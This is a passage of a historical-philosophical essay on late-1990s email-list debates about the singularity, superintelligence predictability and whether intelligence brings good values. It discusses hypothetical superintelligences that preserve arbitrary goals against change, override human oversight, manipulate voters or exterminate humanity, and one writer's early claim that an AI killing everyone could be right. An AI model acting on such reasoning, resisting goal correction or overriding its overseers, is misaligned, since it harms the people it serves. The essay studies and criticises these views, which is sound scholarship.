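Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between humans and goldfish because it assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence and that none can understand anything ranked much higher. Hanson thought it mattered far more whether a mind could handle abstractions at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and narrow ones, which cannot. Our ancestors crossed that line when they acquired language, and goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they never crossed it. The same obstacle would not keep us from understanding a superintelligence.

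If the new minds required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason why someone could not explain them to us, or why we could not work them out ourselves. He pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers in only a few years of serious thought. When a subject is too complex for one person, a group can divide it up, and groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. He saw the future fading into a "fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than hidden behind the opaque wall that Vinge described.

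Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's objection. Hanson does seem to have refuted the comparison with goldfish, but a person can express something without grasping it. The benevolent machine that dams a river could give its reason in ten million pages of ordinary English. A thousand people might each understand their share of the pages, and still nobody might be able to tell whether the dam was a good idea. Hanson's argument also requires someone to do the explaining, and the obvious candidate is the machine, which might refuse or lie.

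Damien Sullivan argued from the theory of computation, in a comment he had written for the Extropians list some time earlier. He was answering Yudkowsky, who believed that superhuman "Powers" might work out why there is something rather than nothing. Sullivan relied on the Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that one simple kind of idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. Many people can act as such a computer if they are patient and have enough paper. A greater mind might be faster or hold more at once, but Sullivan compared this to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with four kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought believing in minds so far above us was a matter of faith.

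He illustrated this with a picture from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square represents all truths and a branching tree inside it represents those that a systematic procedure can reach. A newborn Power might find every branch that humans have explored as obvious as we find the counting numbers. It could quickly explore several more layers, but a broad-minded human with enough time might well follow it there. In July 1998, Hanson passed on a remark by Sullivan, who called believers in "magical" superintelligence incoherent because they used the Church–Turing thesis to show that artificial intelligence was possible, then assumed that the result would exceed the limits set by the thesis. Vinge replied that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

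But a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. If a machine performs a million billion steps a second, someone retracing its work by hand at one step a second would need about 32 million years to cover a single second of its thinking, and might finish with no idea what it had been thinking about. Sullivan conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that beings a thousand times faster than us might arise and "swamp us all", though he did not think this inevitable. He claimed only that a person could understand anything a Power did "given time and data", but Wiener had worried that people would not have enough time.

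Finney (1998) asked whether the lesser creatures in these comparisons are really as clueless as people assume. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, so their failure to understand us tells us little. For a fairer comparison, he considered something insects do have, a working model of the world. A butterfly can find flowers and knows when to rest. It also avoids large animals, and since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies, its model is partly right about humans. Lice, fleas and roaches have models good enough to let them live off us. Finney concluded that we might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example.

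But a butterfly's instincts work because natural selection tested them against large animals over millions of years. They don't help against insecticide, which is new. Humans have no history with superintelligence, so our simple conclusions would have to come from theory, which is less reliable than that kind of testing. Finney's argument also gives no reason for comfort, because the butterfly is right that humans are dangerous.

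### Prediction without certainty

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He argued that to predict something, we need only grounds for assigning different probabilities to different futures, not certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving a Clinton victory a very high probability. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world with superintelligence in it.

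One way to learn about a superintelligence is to work out what even it cannot do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is one reason to think nobody can. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so people can apparently discover new limits without discovering new physics. Nielsen's example from computer science is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit given only a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, whatever program it runs.

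Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable. He accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

These limits rule out very little of what people fear, because a machine that cannot travel faster than light could still take over the Earth. Nielsen had shown only that we are not totally ignorant, and he granted that the constraints were "arguably not so interesting". He was also not sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which people forecast badly even in their own society.

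Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate us. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that machines might prefer some niche that humans do not occupy. This argument comes closer to addressing what people fear, but it depends on the machines' goals. Feynman is weak evidence about those, because he was human and could do physics without being president.

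Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, pointed out that predictability depends on who is predicting. He thought nobody had an adequate model of modern civilisation, so the future was already unpredictable for most people, and faster change would leave them about as confused as before. But he expected research organisations to build better and better models of the whole system, which might let them predict its behaviour more accurately than anyone had before.

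Anders Sandberg complained about the claim's effect on people who believed it. Damien Broderick, who had written a book on the singularity, quoted him at length. Sandberg distinguished three versions of the idea: a point where progress starts to slow, a horizon beyond which we can no longer predict much, and a "Transcension" in which we become something completely different and unknowable. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous version. Many discussions of it ended with somebody saying we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as religious believers end an inquiry by calling something the will of God. He also thought it made people feel helpless.

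Hanson applied this complaint to Vinge's own word, "unknowable", which he said had become a "mental block" for a great many smart people. Many of Vinge's fans regularly scolded others for trying to analyse the future at all, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them.

Sandberg's complaint cannot refute Vinge by itself, because a belief can stop inquiry and still be true. Hardly anyone now tries to design a perpetual motion machine, for example, because physics gives them a good reason not to. But the complaint does raise the standard of evidence, since people should have a better reason than a comparison with goldfish before they give up a whole field of study.

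### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom also called unpredictability a mental block, but he mainly objected that people had included it in the definition of "singularity". He separated that definition into three ideas, which he named Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality means that technical progress becomes so fast that its graph rises almost straight up. Superintelligence means that minds far beyond ours come to exist. Unpredictability is the claim that we know little about the world after the singularity and cannot know more.

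Vinge seemed to believe in explosive progress, superintelligence and Unpredictability, but the first two could be true without the third. If superintelligence arrived and progress exploded, but the main results were what people had expected, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this was a purely verbal question, but worth clearing up so that people did not misunderstand one another. Defining "singularity" as all three can also mislead someone who has good evidence only for fast progress and superintelligence. They may announce that a singularity is coming, and so accept Unpredictability without having seen an argument for it.

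Bostrom also argued that if Unpredictability were true, trying to steer towards a good singularity would be pointless, because nobody could tell where any present action would lead. A reckless project would seem as likely to turn out well as a careful one. This does not prove that Unpredictability is false, since we might really be that helpless, but people who believe it seldom behave as if they were. Vinge himself wrote in his replies that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one, which he could hardly have known if nothing about the outcome could be foreseen. In his later work *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom still called it "misguided" to think that we can or should plan for the future without any prediction at all.

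In 1998 he made two predictions. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there might not be several. He did not say why a superintelligence would spread, but his later argument about instrumental goals would explain it, whatever its final goals were.

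### Park benches

Bostrom thought we might be able to predict much more if we knew a superintelligence's values. Humans will create the superintelligences or become them, so they should be able to influence what those values are. The values will determine what the world looks like, because a superintelligence with advanced technology will be very good at making the world conform to them. One could therefore argue that we can predict the future after the singularity just by working out what values the builders will have.

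The prediction would fail if the machine changed its values as it grew more intelligent, but Bostrom denied that it would change its most fundamental ones. He called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and pursue some "worthy" goal. He wrote that this tendency was at most a law of human psychology, and perhaps not even that. A superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

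Bostrom used the example of a superintelligence that makes park benches to argue that the future may be predictable, though out of context it sounds like a warning. If intelligence tended to lead minds towards worthy goals, it should make them abandon one as pointless as making benches. If a superintelligence could keep even this goal, it could also keep whatever sensible goal its makers had given it, and people who knew the makers' values could forecast what it would do. But if greater intelligence changed a mind's goals in some unknown direction, a machine built to cure diseases might do so for a year and then, as it became cleverer, drop medicine for something no human could have guessed. Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals removes this source of unpredictability.

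Moral convergence would also make a superintelligence predictable, since it implies that a superintelligence will do what is right, whoever built it. But to predict its actions we would have to know what is right, and philosophers disagree about that. Under Bostrom's view, we only have to know what the makers value, and we can at least ask them.

Separating intelligence from goals also has a drawback that Bostrom did not dwell on. If intelligence does not lead a machine to abandon the goal its makers gave it, it will not lead the machine to correct their mistakes in that goal either. He accepted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but added that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made" and that it would otherwise have its creators' values.

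This makes the danger sound easier to avoid than it may be, because a mistake with serious results can still be easy to make. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory wanted something reasonable and only failed to mention that he also wanted to sell the bottles. A furniture company might accidentally build a machine that fills the universe with benches, just by describing the machine's purpose carelessly. Bostrom later took the danger more seriously, and by 2012 he thought that a machine with a simple, arbitrary goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If he was right, the main difficulty is avoiding this mistake.

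### The track hypothesis

Bostrom suggested that the only plausible candidates were a fairly small number of values that many of the most influential people would probably hold around the time someone created the first superintelligence. Each value defines what he called an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much good as possible according to that value. If the value is pleasure, for example, the attractor is whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Bostrom predicted that the world would probably settle into one of these attractors as the superintelligence rearranged all the matter within its reach, gradually or perhaps very quickly. Under this "track hypothesis", as he called it, events might take any of several tracks, but once on one they would inexorably follow it to the end.

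He had been working on the idea for more than a year. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) illustrated it with a story that he admitted was "somewhat ludicrous". In the story, every civilization like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Either religion inspires such zeal that it dominates the surrounding culture, then uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts. The stronger it gets, the better this works, until it controls the Earth. It then turns as much of the cosmos as it can into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer to god A or god B. *Attractors and Values*, a version of the passage from an email list, describes the universe in this story as having two attractors, one for each religion.

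Someone who knew all this before either religion arose could not predict which would win, but they would know that one of two outcomes would almost certainly occur, and they could describe both. By Nielsen's standard this prediction is very informative, because it gives each outcome a probability of about a half and everything else almost nothing.

In the same essay, Bostrom considered a rival idea, the convergence thesis, under which civilizations all tend towards the same final state wherever they start. He observed that if every civilization ours could become shared the same fate, we would be powerless to change the world in the long run. Trying to steer the future would then be as pointless as if it were totally unpredictable. People have a reason to steer only if different choices lead to different places and they can foresee something about where each leads, and the track hypothesis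 meets both conditions.

In a July 1997 message, Bostrom was more specific about whose values would count. He wrote that one could argue that the "higher-order desires" of influential people in the society that developed the first superintelligence would determine all later history in a growing sphere around the Earth. A higher-order desire is a desire about what to desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Smokers often give in to the craving today, but once technology lets people edit their desires, they can delete the craving and act on the wish.

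For the track hypothesis to hold, intelligence must be separable from goals, one value must win, and whoever holds that value must want as much of it as possible. Most people, however, value many things and are content with enough of each. If several groups had superintelligences, they might strike a bargain that matched nobody's ideal, or competition might favour the most ruthless machines, whatever their makers had valued. The forecaster also has to know who will be powerful at some future date and what they will want, and Nielsen had doubted that anyone could say much about such things. Bostrom had therefore moved much of the uncertainty from the machines to their makers, which was still an advance because we know much more about people than about minds that do not exist yet.

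Bostrom recognised other limits. Even if we knew which value would win, it might be hard to compute what physical structure would maximise it. We might also be unable to imagine what it would be like to live in that future, or how the "hyper-blissful" experiences in a universe full of pleasure would feel. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he insisted that humans could still usefully predict many aspects of how posthumans would think and behave, just as a person who has never tasted alcohol can predict quite well what a drunk will do next.

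### What Vinge gave up

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still found this mild version very credible. He kept the strong version only as an intuition, and wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, still expresses the strong version in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he describes the singularity as a point after which "we cannot conceive of life".

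Vinge had begun to suspect that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Awareness is probably a very small part of what goes on in a human mind, which relies on unconscious abilities for many things, including creativity. A superhuman might therefore be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition" that unconsciously coordinated vast amounts of information. Vinge borrowed Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simpler agents and imagined a top agent that made the decisions but was not much deeper than a person. Sullivan replied on the list that companies already work this way. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on more processing than any human could do alone.

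A superintelligent creature might be easy to talk to, and it could perhaps tell us what it wanted. But it might not know why it intuitively favoured a particular plan, just as people cannot explain how they recognise a face. We could then know its goals even though nobody, including the creature itself, could follow its reasons.

Hanson was mostly satisfied. On 7 September, he wrote that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, though he "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson now thought the main disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now are hard to imagine. Vinge expected change on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman machines, which he thought might arrive within decades. Hanson wanted to see an analysis that supported that expectation.

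In a message that Hanson answered on 11 September, Yudkowsky said that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody developed it into a specific model. Five days later, Vinge told the list that his two claims did not specify or restrict the form of the post-human world at all. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle," and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

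Hanson's summary was a little unfair, because Vinge also claimed that the changes would be harder to understand than any before them. But he did not say how much harder, and "qualitatively less understandable" is compatible with nearly everything his critics had said. Bostrom, for instance, could accept it and still believe that the future had only a handful of tracks.

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke his fans. Vinge instead replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. Yet in his message of 16 September he rated a very fast transition as the most likely outcome. Bostrom's argument gives people even more reason to speculate in that case. If a machine's values determine the future and nobody has time to correct them, people have to think about them beforehand.

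The retreat did not make Vinge's picture of the future any safer. The novelist David Brin had listed the singularity and self-destruction as separate possibilities in his comment, and Vinge answered that, unfortunately, his kind of singularity could still destroy humanity as a side effect. Most of the critics' arguments did not address this danger, because they were about how much humans could know. People would still have to stop Bostrom's bench-maker, even though anyone could understand its goal and foresee what it would do to the Earth.

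## Did the early writers think intelligence would bring good values?

Bostrom's bench-maker keeps its pointless goal however intelligent it becomes. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that any superintelligence would behave this way. He expected a superintelligence to see that benches do not matter, work out what does, and act on it. Many optimistic writers of the time also hoped that wisdom would come with intelligence, but Yudkowsky went further and accepted that the right thing for a superintelligence to do might be to kill everyone.

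### The case for trusting a superintelligence

In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky asked whether the singularity was a good thing and answered "Yes". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Questions about what is right have true answers, which do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. No human knows those answers.
3. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working them out.
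4. It would also be more likely to be influenced by them, and better equipped to act on them.
5. So anyone who wants the right thing to happen, without knowing what it is, should help to create a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky called the philosophy behind the first two steps Externalism. In a January 1999 message, he wrote that what to do now is the same kind of question as what a particle's mass is. He thought our instincts have no influence on the answer, so he expected moral truth to be about as strange and unintuitive as quantum physics.

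This let him call the outcome good even though he did not know whether singularities "upgrade mortal races, or disassemble us for spare atoms". If superintelligences did exterminate you, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that you would "helpfully commit suicide" once you were intelligent enough to understand them.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was assuming moral questions have true answers. If morality was instead an arbitrary product of evolution that differed between observers, he admitted, he could be "suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

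Finney questioned Yudkowsky's assumption in December 1998. He argued that if a moral system is any procedure that ranks a creature's possible actions, there could be infinitely many, because there are infinitely many computer programs. He asked what makes one of them the true one. Yudkowsky replied that one could ask the same about reality, since something must make one description of the world the true one. He did not know the answer to either question, or whether an objective morality existed, and he hoped a superintelligence would find out.

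The comparison with reality has a weakness, because a creature that mistakes a cliff for a meadow soon finds out, while one with a mistaken goal may never run into anything that corrects it. Yudkowsky saw this problem. In a passage that Fabulich (1998) quotes, he wrote that no experiment can test the value of a choice and that "we have no perceptions" of it. He thought the problem was probably impossible for a human mind, and concluded that it was time to build a better mind. But if no evidence about moral truth reaches anybody, extra intelligence may not help much.

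The comment says little about why a superintelligence that found the moral truth would be moved by it. In *Singularity Analysis*, a longer essay that he began as a reply to the other commentators, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a mind that keeps rewriting itself has to re-examine its goals with every change of design. It can work out a goal again each time if it has good reasons for it, but an arbitrary goal that drops out even once will not come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, above some level of intelligence, justified goals are certain to win out over arbitrary ones, at least in machines that humans could design. He thought they were nearly certain to win in practice even if there is no such level.

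This argument treats an arbitrary goal as incidental to how a mind redesigns itself. But a mind that wanted to make benches would have a strong reason to preserve that goal, because a successor without it would build fewer benches. Before adopting a new design, it would check that the new version still wanted to make them.

Yudkowsky did consider that he might be wrong about this. The essay lists sixteen ways humans and superintelligences might end up in the same world. The last is that superintelligences keep "essentially arbitrary goals", perhaps even ones that humans programmed. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned readers not to try it.

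### Unknowable and good

Yudkowsky also believed that superintelligent minds would be unknowable, and by autumn 1998 he defended the idea more firmly than Vinge did. He gave two reasons, which he called the complexity barrier and the simplicity barrier.

The complexity barrier was Yudkowsky's answer to Sullivan, who had argued that a person with enough time and paper can understand anything a machine can compute. Yudkowsky imagined a computation that requires a machine with at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so a person might work through the computation a piece at a time but could never hold all of it in mind. He said that if he simulated all of a person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse one of that person's thoughts. He also expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to write short programs so dense that humans could read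 every line and still miss what mattered about them.

The simplicity barrier is the idea that forecasts would fail because the things they rely on would disappear. Yudkowsky thought nearly everything we take for granted rests on evolution, everyday physics or the game theory of creatures that compete and cooperate. Our social emotions, for example, come from that game theory. A superintelligence could replace all three foundations.

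Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was beyond our comprehension in its "internal processes", but not necessarily in its goals. He thought what happened to humans would depend mainly on three questions: whether superintelligences need our atoms, whether they consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, we would die. If they valued us but would not force us, we would live in comfort until we chose to upgrade. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, found that the arguments changed monthly, and concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea".

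Yudkowsky thought that humans could not follow a superintelligence's thoughts and did not know what it would want, but could trust it because it would want what was right. Unknowability is consistent with this belief in moral convergence, so a writer who calls superintelligence unknowable may accept the orthogonality thesis, reject it as Yudkowsky did, or never have thought about it.

Yudkowsky noticed a problem with this combination himself. In a message of 7 December 1998, he recalled that he had once predicted that the new powers would be ethical, and had been happy until he admitted that he had no idea what "ethical" meant (Yudkowsky 1998). He had really predicted that titanic powers would follow a purpose he could not foresee, "with no reason not to flatten anything in their way", and that we would approve if we were intelligent enough.

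Put like that, the prediction offers no comfort, because nothing a human could observe would count against it. Whether the machines cured every disease or ground up the human race for its atoms, they would be doing the right thing according to the prediction. Sceptical theists are in a similar position when faced with an apparently pointless evil.

### Four days in December

Bostrom opened the exchange on the Extropians list on 4 December 1998 by disputing the claim that nobody knows what is right. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If we already know a few such truths, he argued, causing a singularity at any cost may not be the best thing to do. For instance, it might matter morally that people now alive get the chance to live through it. He felt pretty sure that we ought to postpone the singularity by a year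 if that would greatly improve everyone's chances.

Yudkowsky answered the same day. He thought it at least 90 per cent likely that the torture was "not right", but he would not say he knew it was wrong, though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Bostrom had also argued that "good" is a word in a human language, so it is no surprise if its meaning is tied to human concerns. Yudkowsky replied that someone could also defend a flat Earth by pointing out that "true" is a word in a human language. He feared that human morality might be wrong, which he considered worse than its being arbitrary.

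He saw no need to plan for human survival either. If preserving living people was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would see that and do it. Meanwhile, 150,000 people were dying every day, and the longer the singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. If superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he could see no way of finding out "short of trying it", which could kill everyone.

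In his next message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply of 6 December, Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He was willing to agree that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad. Whether it would be motivated to act on this was "a different question" that depended on how altruistic the mind was.

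A swindler may understand exactly why it is wrong to rob pensioners, and be able to explain it better than his victims could. He uses his understanding of what people owe one another to choose his lies. More intelligence would improve both his moral reasoning and his swindling. A superintelligence might likewise answer every ethical question perfectly and still ignore those answers when deciding what to do.

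Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is fully possible, since some hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some reluctance to do it. (Those who deny this are called externalists. Yudkowsky's Externalism was a different doctrine, and he needed the claim they deny to be true.) But a stronger desire can override that reluctance. A machine could also know precisely which acts humans judge to be wrong, and why, without judging them wrong itself.

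Bostrom's evidence, the existence of wicked geniuses, was fairly thin. The cleverest human is close to the average one by the standards of a superintelligence, so we can learn little from wicked geniuses about minds far above theirs. But they do show that high intelligence doesn't always bring goodness, so anyone who thinks it must do so at higher levels needs to explain why. The point also doesn't depend on whether moral truth exists. Bostrom (1998) wrote on 9 December that he was not claiming there were objective truths in ethics.

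Yudkowsky attacked Bostrom's remedy but did not really answer the point about motivation. Bostrom wanted to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link them to a morality that highly valued human survival. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the builders got it wrong or if two of the values conflicted. The machine might try to remove the source of the conflict, and he said he would prefer to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds.

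He then asked Bostrom to define "human". Suppose the builders order a machine to keep humans alive, and define a human rigidly as a creature with a body and brain like ours. The machine may forbid people to copy their minds into computers or to alter their brains to relieve boredom, because the results would not count as human. People would live for trillions of years, Yudkowsky wrote, "endlessly screaming". Like the talisman in Wiener's tale, the machine would fulfil its admirable purpose perfectly.

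His deeper worry was whether errors in the starting design would cancel out or build up as a mind grew. He wanted programmers to make the machine look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of answers, in the hope that the errors would cancel. He had argued in the symposium comment that this design was also safer. If every goal depends on a chain of reasons and the reasoning breaks down, the machine loses the goal and stops, whereas a machine with an imposed goal carries on. But a machine that reasons badly might just as easily arrive at a terrible new goal as at none. He put the chance that imposed values could lead to "paradise" at 1 per cent. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans, since kindness to humans might not be what morality required.

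On 7 December Bostrom (1998) explained why he saw no contradiction in his proposal. He argued that a superintelligence could work out what we mean by words such as "good" and how we intended to apply them. Humans would therefore have to define a moral system that values their survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the machine a strong desire to follow it. He admitted that humans might be finished if they got this wrong, but he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's hell was small. He also thought builders could reduce it further with safeguards, such as a clause allowing democratic decisions by humans or their descendants to overrule the other rules.

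Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom suggested climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive. He also offered an argument meant to work on Yudkowsky's own terms. The universe has plenty of resources, so keeping humans would use few of them, while destroying humanity would be a catastrophe if human life turned out to have great moral value.

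The next day John Clark, another member, objected that nobody can hardwire security into a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. Bostrom replied that the trick was to choose the machine's values so that it would not want to hurt us, rather than to coerce it. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," he said. Under Bostrom's proposal, Vinge's prisoner would be harmless because it would not want to do anything that the house prevented it from doing.

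Later work has supported Bostrom on motivation and Yudkowsky on the difficulty of the remedy. Bostrom kept his distinction in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. The game-playing systems in Dung's paper are small-scale examples of what Yudkowsky feared. By 2012, Bostrom also took the difficulty of the remedy more seriously.

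Even the democratic safeguard has the problem it was meant to solve. Somebody has to define "human or human descendant" before anyone can count the votes. If the likely result conflicted with a machine's goals, the machine might create a billion obedient descendants or persuade the existing voters to change their minds.

Yudkowsky's own remedy is no better, because a machine will look for correct moral answers and care about them only if somebody builds it to. If Bostrom was right that intelligence does not make a machine good, and Yudkowsky was right that people will probably fail to make it good, the prospects are worse than either of them believed at the time.

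### Can a machine keep the values it starts with?

The argument resumed in February 1999 over a sentence for a list of frequently asked questions. According to the sentence, the makers of superintelligences could build in tolerance and respect for human well-being as part of an "inviolable moral code". In a message Bostrom quoted on 21 February, Yudkowsky wanted to add that some people thought this would be a hideous mistake from a programming perspective.

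Bostrom argued in his defence that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, "per definition". On 23 February Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample. He was trying to abolish his survival instinct because evolution had produced it for reasons unrelated to what was right. He predicted that Bostrom's posthumans would find their own goals whatever they started with, and said he had a formal result to prove it.

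Bostrom wrote back "What?!?", and Yudkowsky set out the derivation on 24 February. In simpler notation than his, it starts with a machine that has no goals and does not know whether anything matters. Let *p* be the probability that something has real value, and let *v(A)* be the value of action A in that case. With probability 1 − *p*, nothing has any value, and every action scores zero. So the machine calculates:

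value of A = *p* × *v(A)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *v(A)*

When the machine compares A with another action, *p* multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher. The machine should therefore act as if something matters, whether *p* is 90 per cent or 1 per cent. It does not yet know what matters, so a sensible first step is to think about the question, and that gives it a goal that nobody gave it. Yudkowsky concluded that any machine able to reason about goals in general would produce new goals in this way, and that these could conflict with the ones its makers had installed.

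The zero in the formula is right only for a machine with no other goals. A bench-making machine would still prefer benches if nothing had real value, so its actions would not all score the same and *p* would no longer cancel. Yudkowsky's derivation also assumes that the machine will do whatever has the highest real value, but a machine could complete the calculation correctly and then go back to making benches. Bostrom had already questioned this assumption in December, when he doubted that knowing the good would be enough to move a machine to act on it.

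Bostrom had meanwhile proposed a compromise. The machine would start with respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and it could change its values once it was intelligent enough to know what it was doing. He compared letting it do so earlier to letting a small child experiment with dangerous drugs. He argued that if there was an objective morality, the machine would discover it and drop the starting values if they were wrong, and that if there was none, people would have lost nothing by protecting themselves. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but he still worried that a conflict between installed and discovered goals might drive the machine insane. He preferred to explain to the machine why a goal made sense.

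The compromise still requires someone to install the starting values correctly. Billy Brown, arguing with Bostrom in the same thread, gave an example of how that might fail. A machine taught that harming humans is wrong might extend the rule to all sentient life and decide that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If its makers had also taught it that force is permissible to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's. Bostrom thought builders could easily avoid this by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. That solution works only if they install this desire correctly, and they may never have formed any intention about how the machine should treat cows.

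In a message of 25 February, Yudkowsky also made an argument that did not rely on objective morality. He argued that goals are an accident of how human minds are put together. A machine's choices would come from everything it knew, so they would shift as it learned, and an absolutely constant set of goals was "a chimera". Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful behaviour, so anything that behaves intelligently must have a goal. His example was a cold but shrewd military commander, who may feel no emotion but has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

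Yudkowsky had less reason for optimism if there was no moral truth to guide a superintelligent machine's choices. The machine could then adopt any goals, and humans would understand neither its thoughts nor its aims.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom then argued about whether people keep their fundamental values. Yudkowsky wrote on 28 February that humans switch them "all the time", for instance whenever someone changes religion. He said his own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom replied that the values people profess are often "official policies" and not what drives them. He said real fundamental values may change too, as they do at puberty, but nobody chooses that change for a reason. He added that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do the best thing to do", which is empty.

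By then Bostrom risked winning the argument merely by definition. In a message to Brown, he had been "almost tempted" to define a fundamental value as a preference that you would not want to change. By that definition, nobody would want to change a fundamental value, though a particular machine might not have any. On 2 March, Yudkowsky asked whether fundamental values were simply whatever values don't change. He denied that any part of a mind both stays fixed and has priority in choosing goals.

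Bostrom answered on 3 March with an imaginary robot, RatioBot, which moves around on a computer screen. One part of the robot is a long list that gives a number to every possible state of its universe. The other part simulates every sequence of ten moves, looks up the results in the list, and carries out the sequence that leads to the highest number. A smarter model, RatioBotII, has an extra part that looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals. These goals depend on how well the robot plans, but its fundamental values, which are the numbers in the list, stay the same.

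Yudkowsky objected that human minds do not work that way. He argued that a person's purpose is a belief of the form "my purpose ought to be X", which can turn out to be false like any other belief, and that the purpose changes when its justification fails. Bostrom had said he wanted everybody to have the chance to be healthy and happy and to live as long as they liked. Yudkowsky asked him whether those values were true. Bostrom replied, "I don't understand that sentence," but he readily agreed that people are not built like RatioBot.

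Most of their disagreement is about whether goals are a kind of belief or numbers in a separate list. If they are beliefs, a mind that gets better at finding the truth will also get better goals, and it cannot recognise the good without being moved by it. Reasoning will not change numbers in a list, however, unless the machine has some reason to edit them. RatioBot is only a toy, but it shows that a mind of the second kind can exist and can become a better planner without becoming kinder. Even if Yudkowsky was right about human purposes, his account could not show that every machine would share them.

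Both men were less certain than their theories suggest. Bostrom called it an open question whether a machine's values would last, though he thought careful builders could probably avoid mistakes that would lead it to exterminate us. Yudkowsky was content to let superhuman minds make their own judgements, but he said he would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that an entity intelligent enough to be sure that wiping out humanity was not a horrible mistake would be able to do it despite his opposition.

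Yudkowsky later gave up the idea that intelligence would bring goodness. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he treated benevolence as something designers have to build in, and by about 2003 his view was much closer to Bostrom's.

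## Does being unable to predict a superintelligence justify fearing it?

In 1998 Yudkowsky believed that no human could follow a superintelligence's thoughts, and he wanted somebody to build one as soon as possible. Den Otter, a transhumanist who posted to the same email lists, agreed that such a mind would be unpredictable but saw that as a reason to fear it. In March 1999 den Otter wrote that any Power (the lists' word for a superintelligence) other than yourself is an unacceptable threat, "because it is completely unpredictable from the human pov".

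Written out, the argument behind that "because" looks roughly like this:

1. Humans cannot predict what a superintelligence will do.
2. If humans cannot predict what a very powerful being will do, it will probably harm them.
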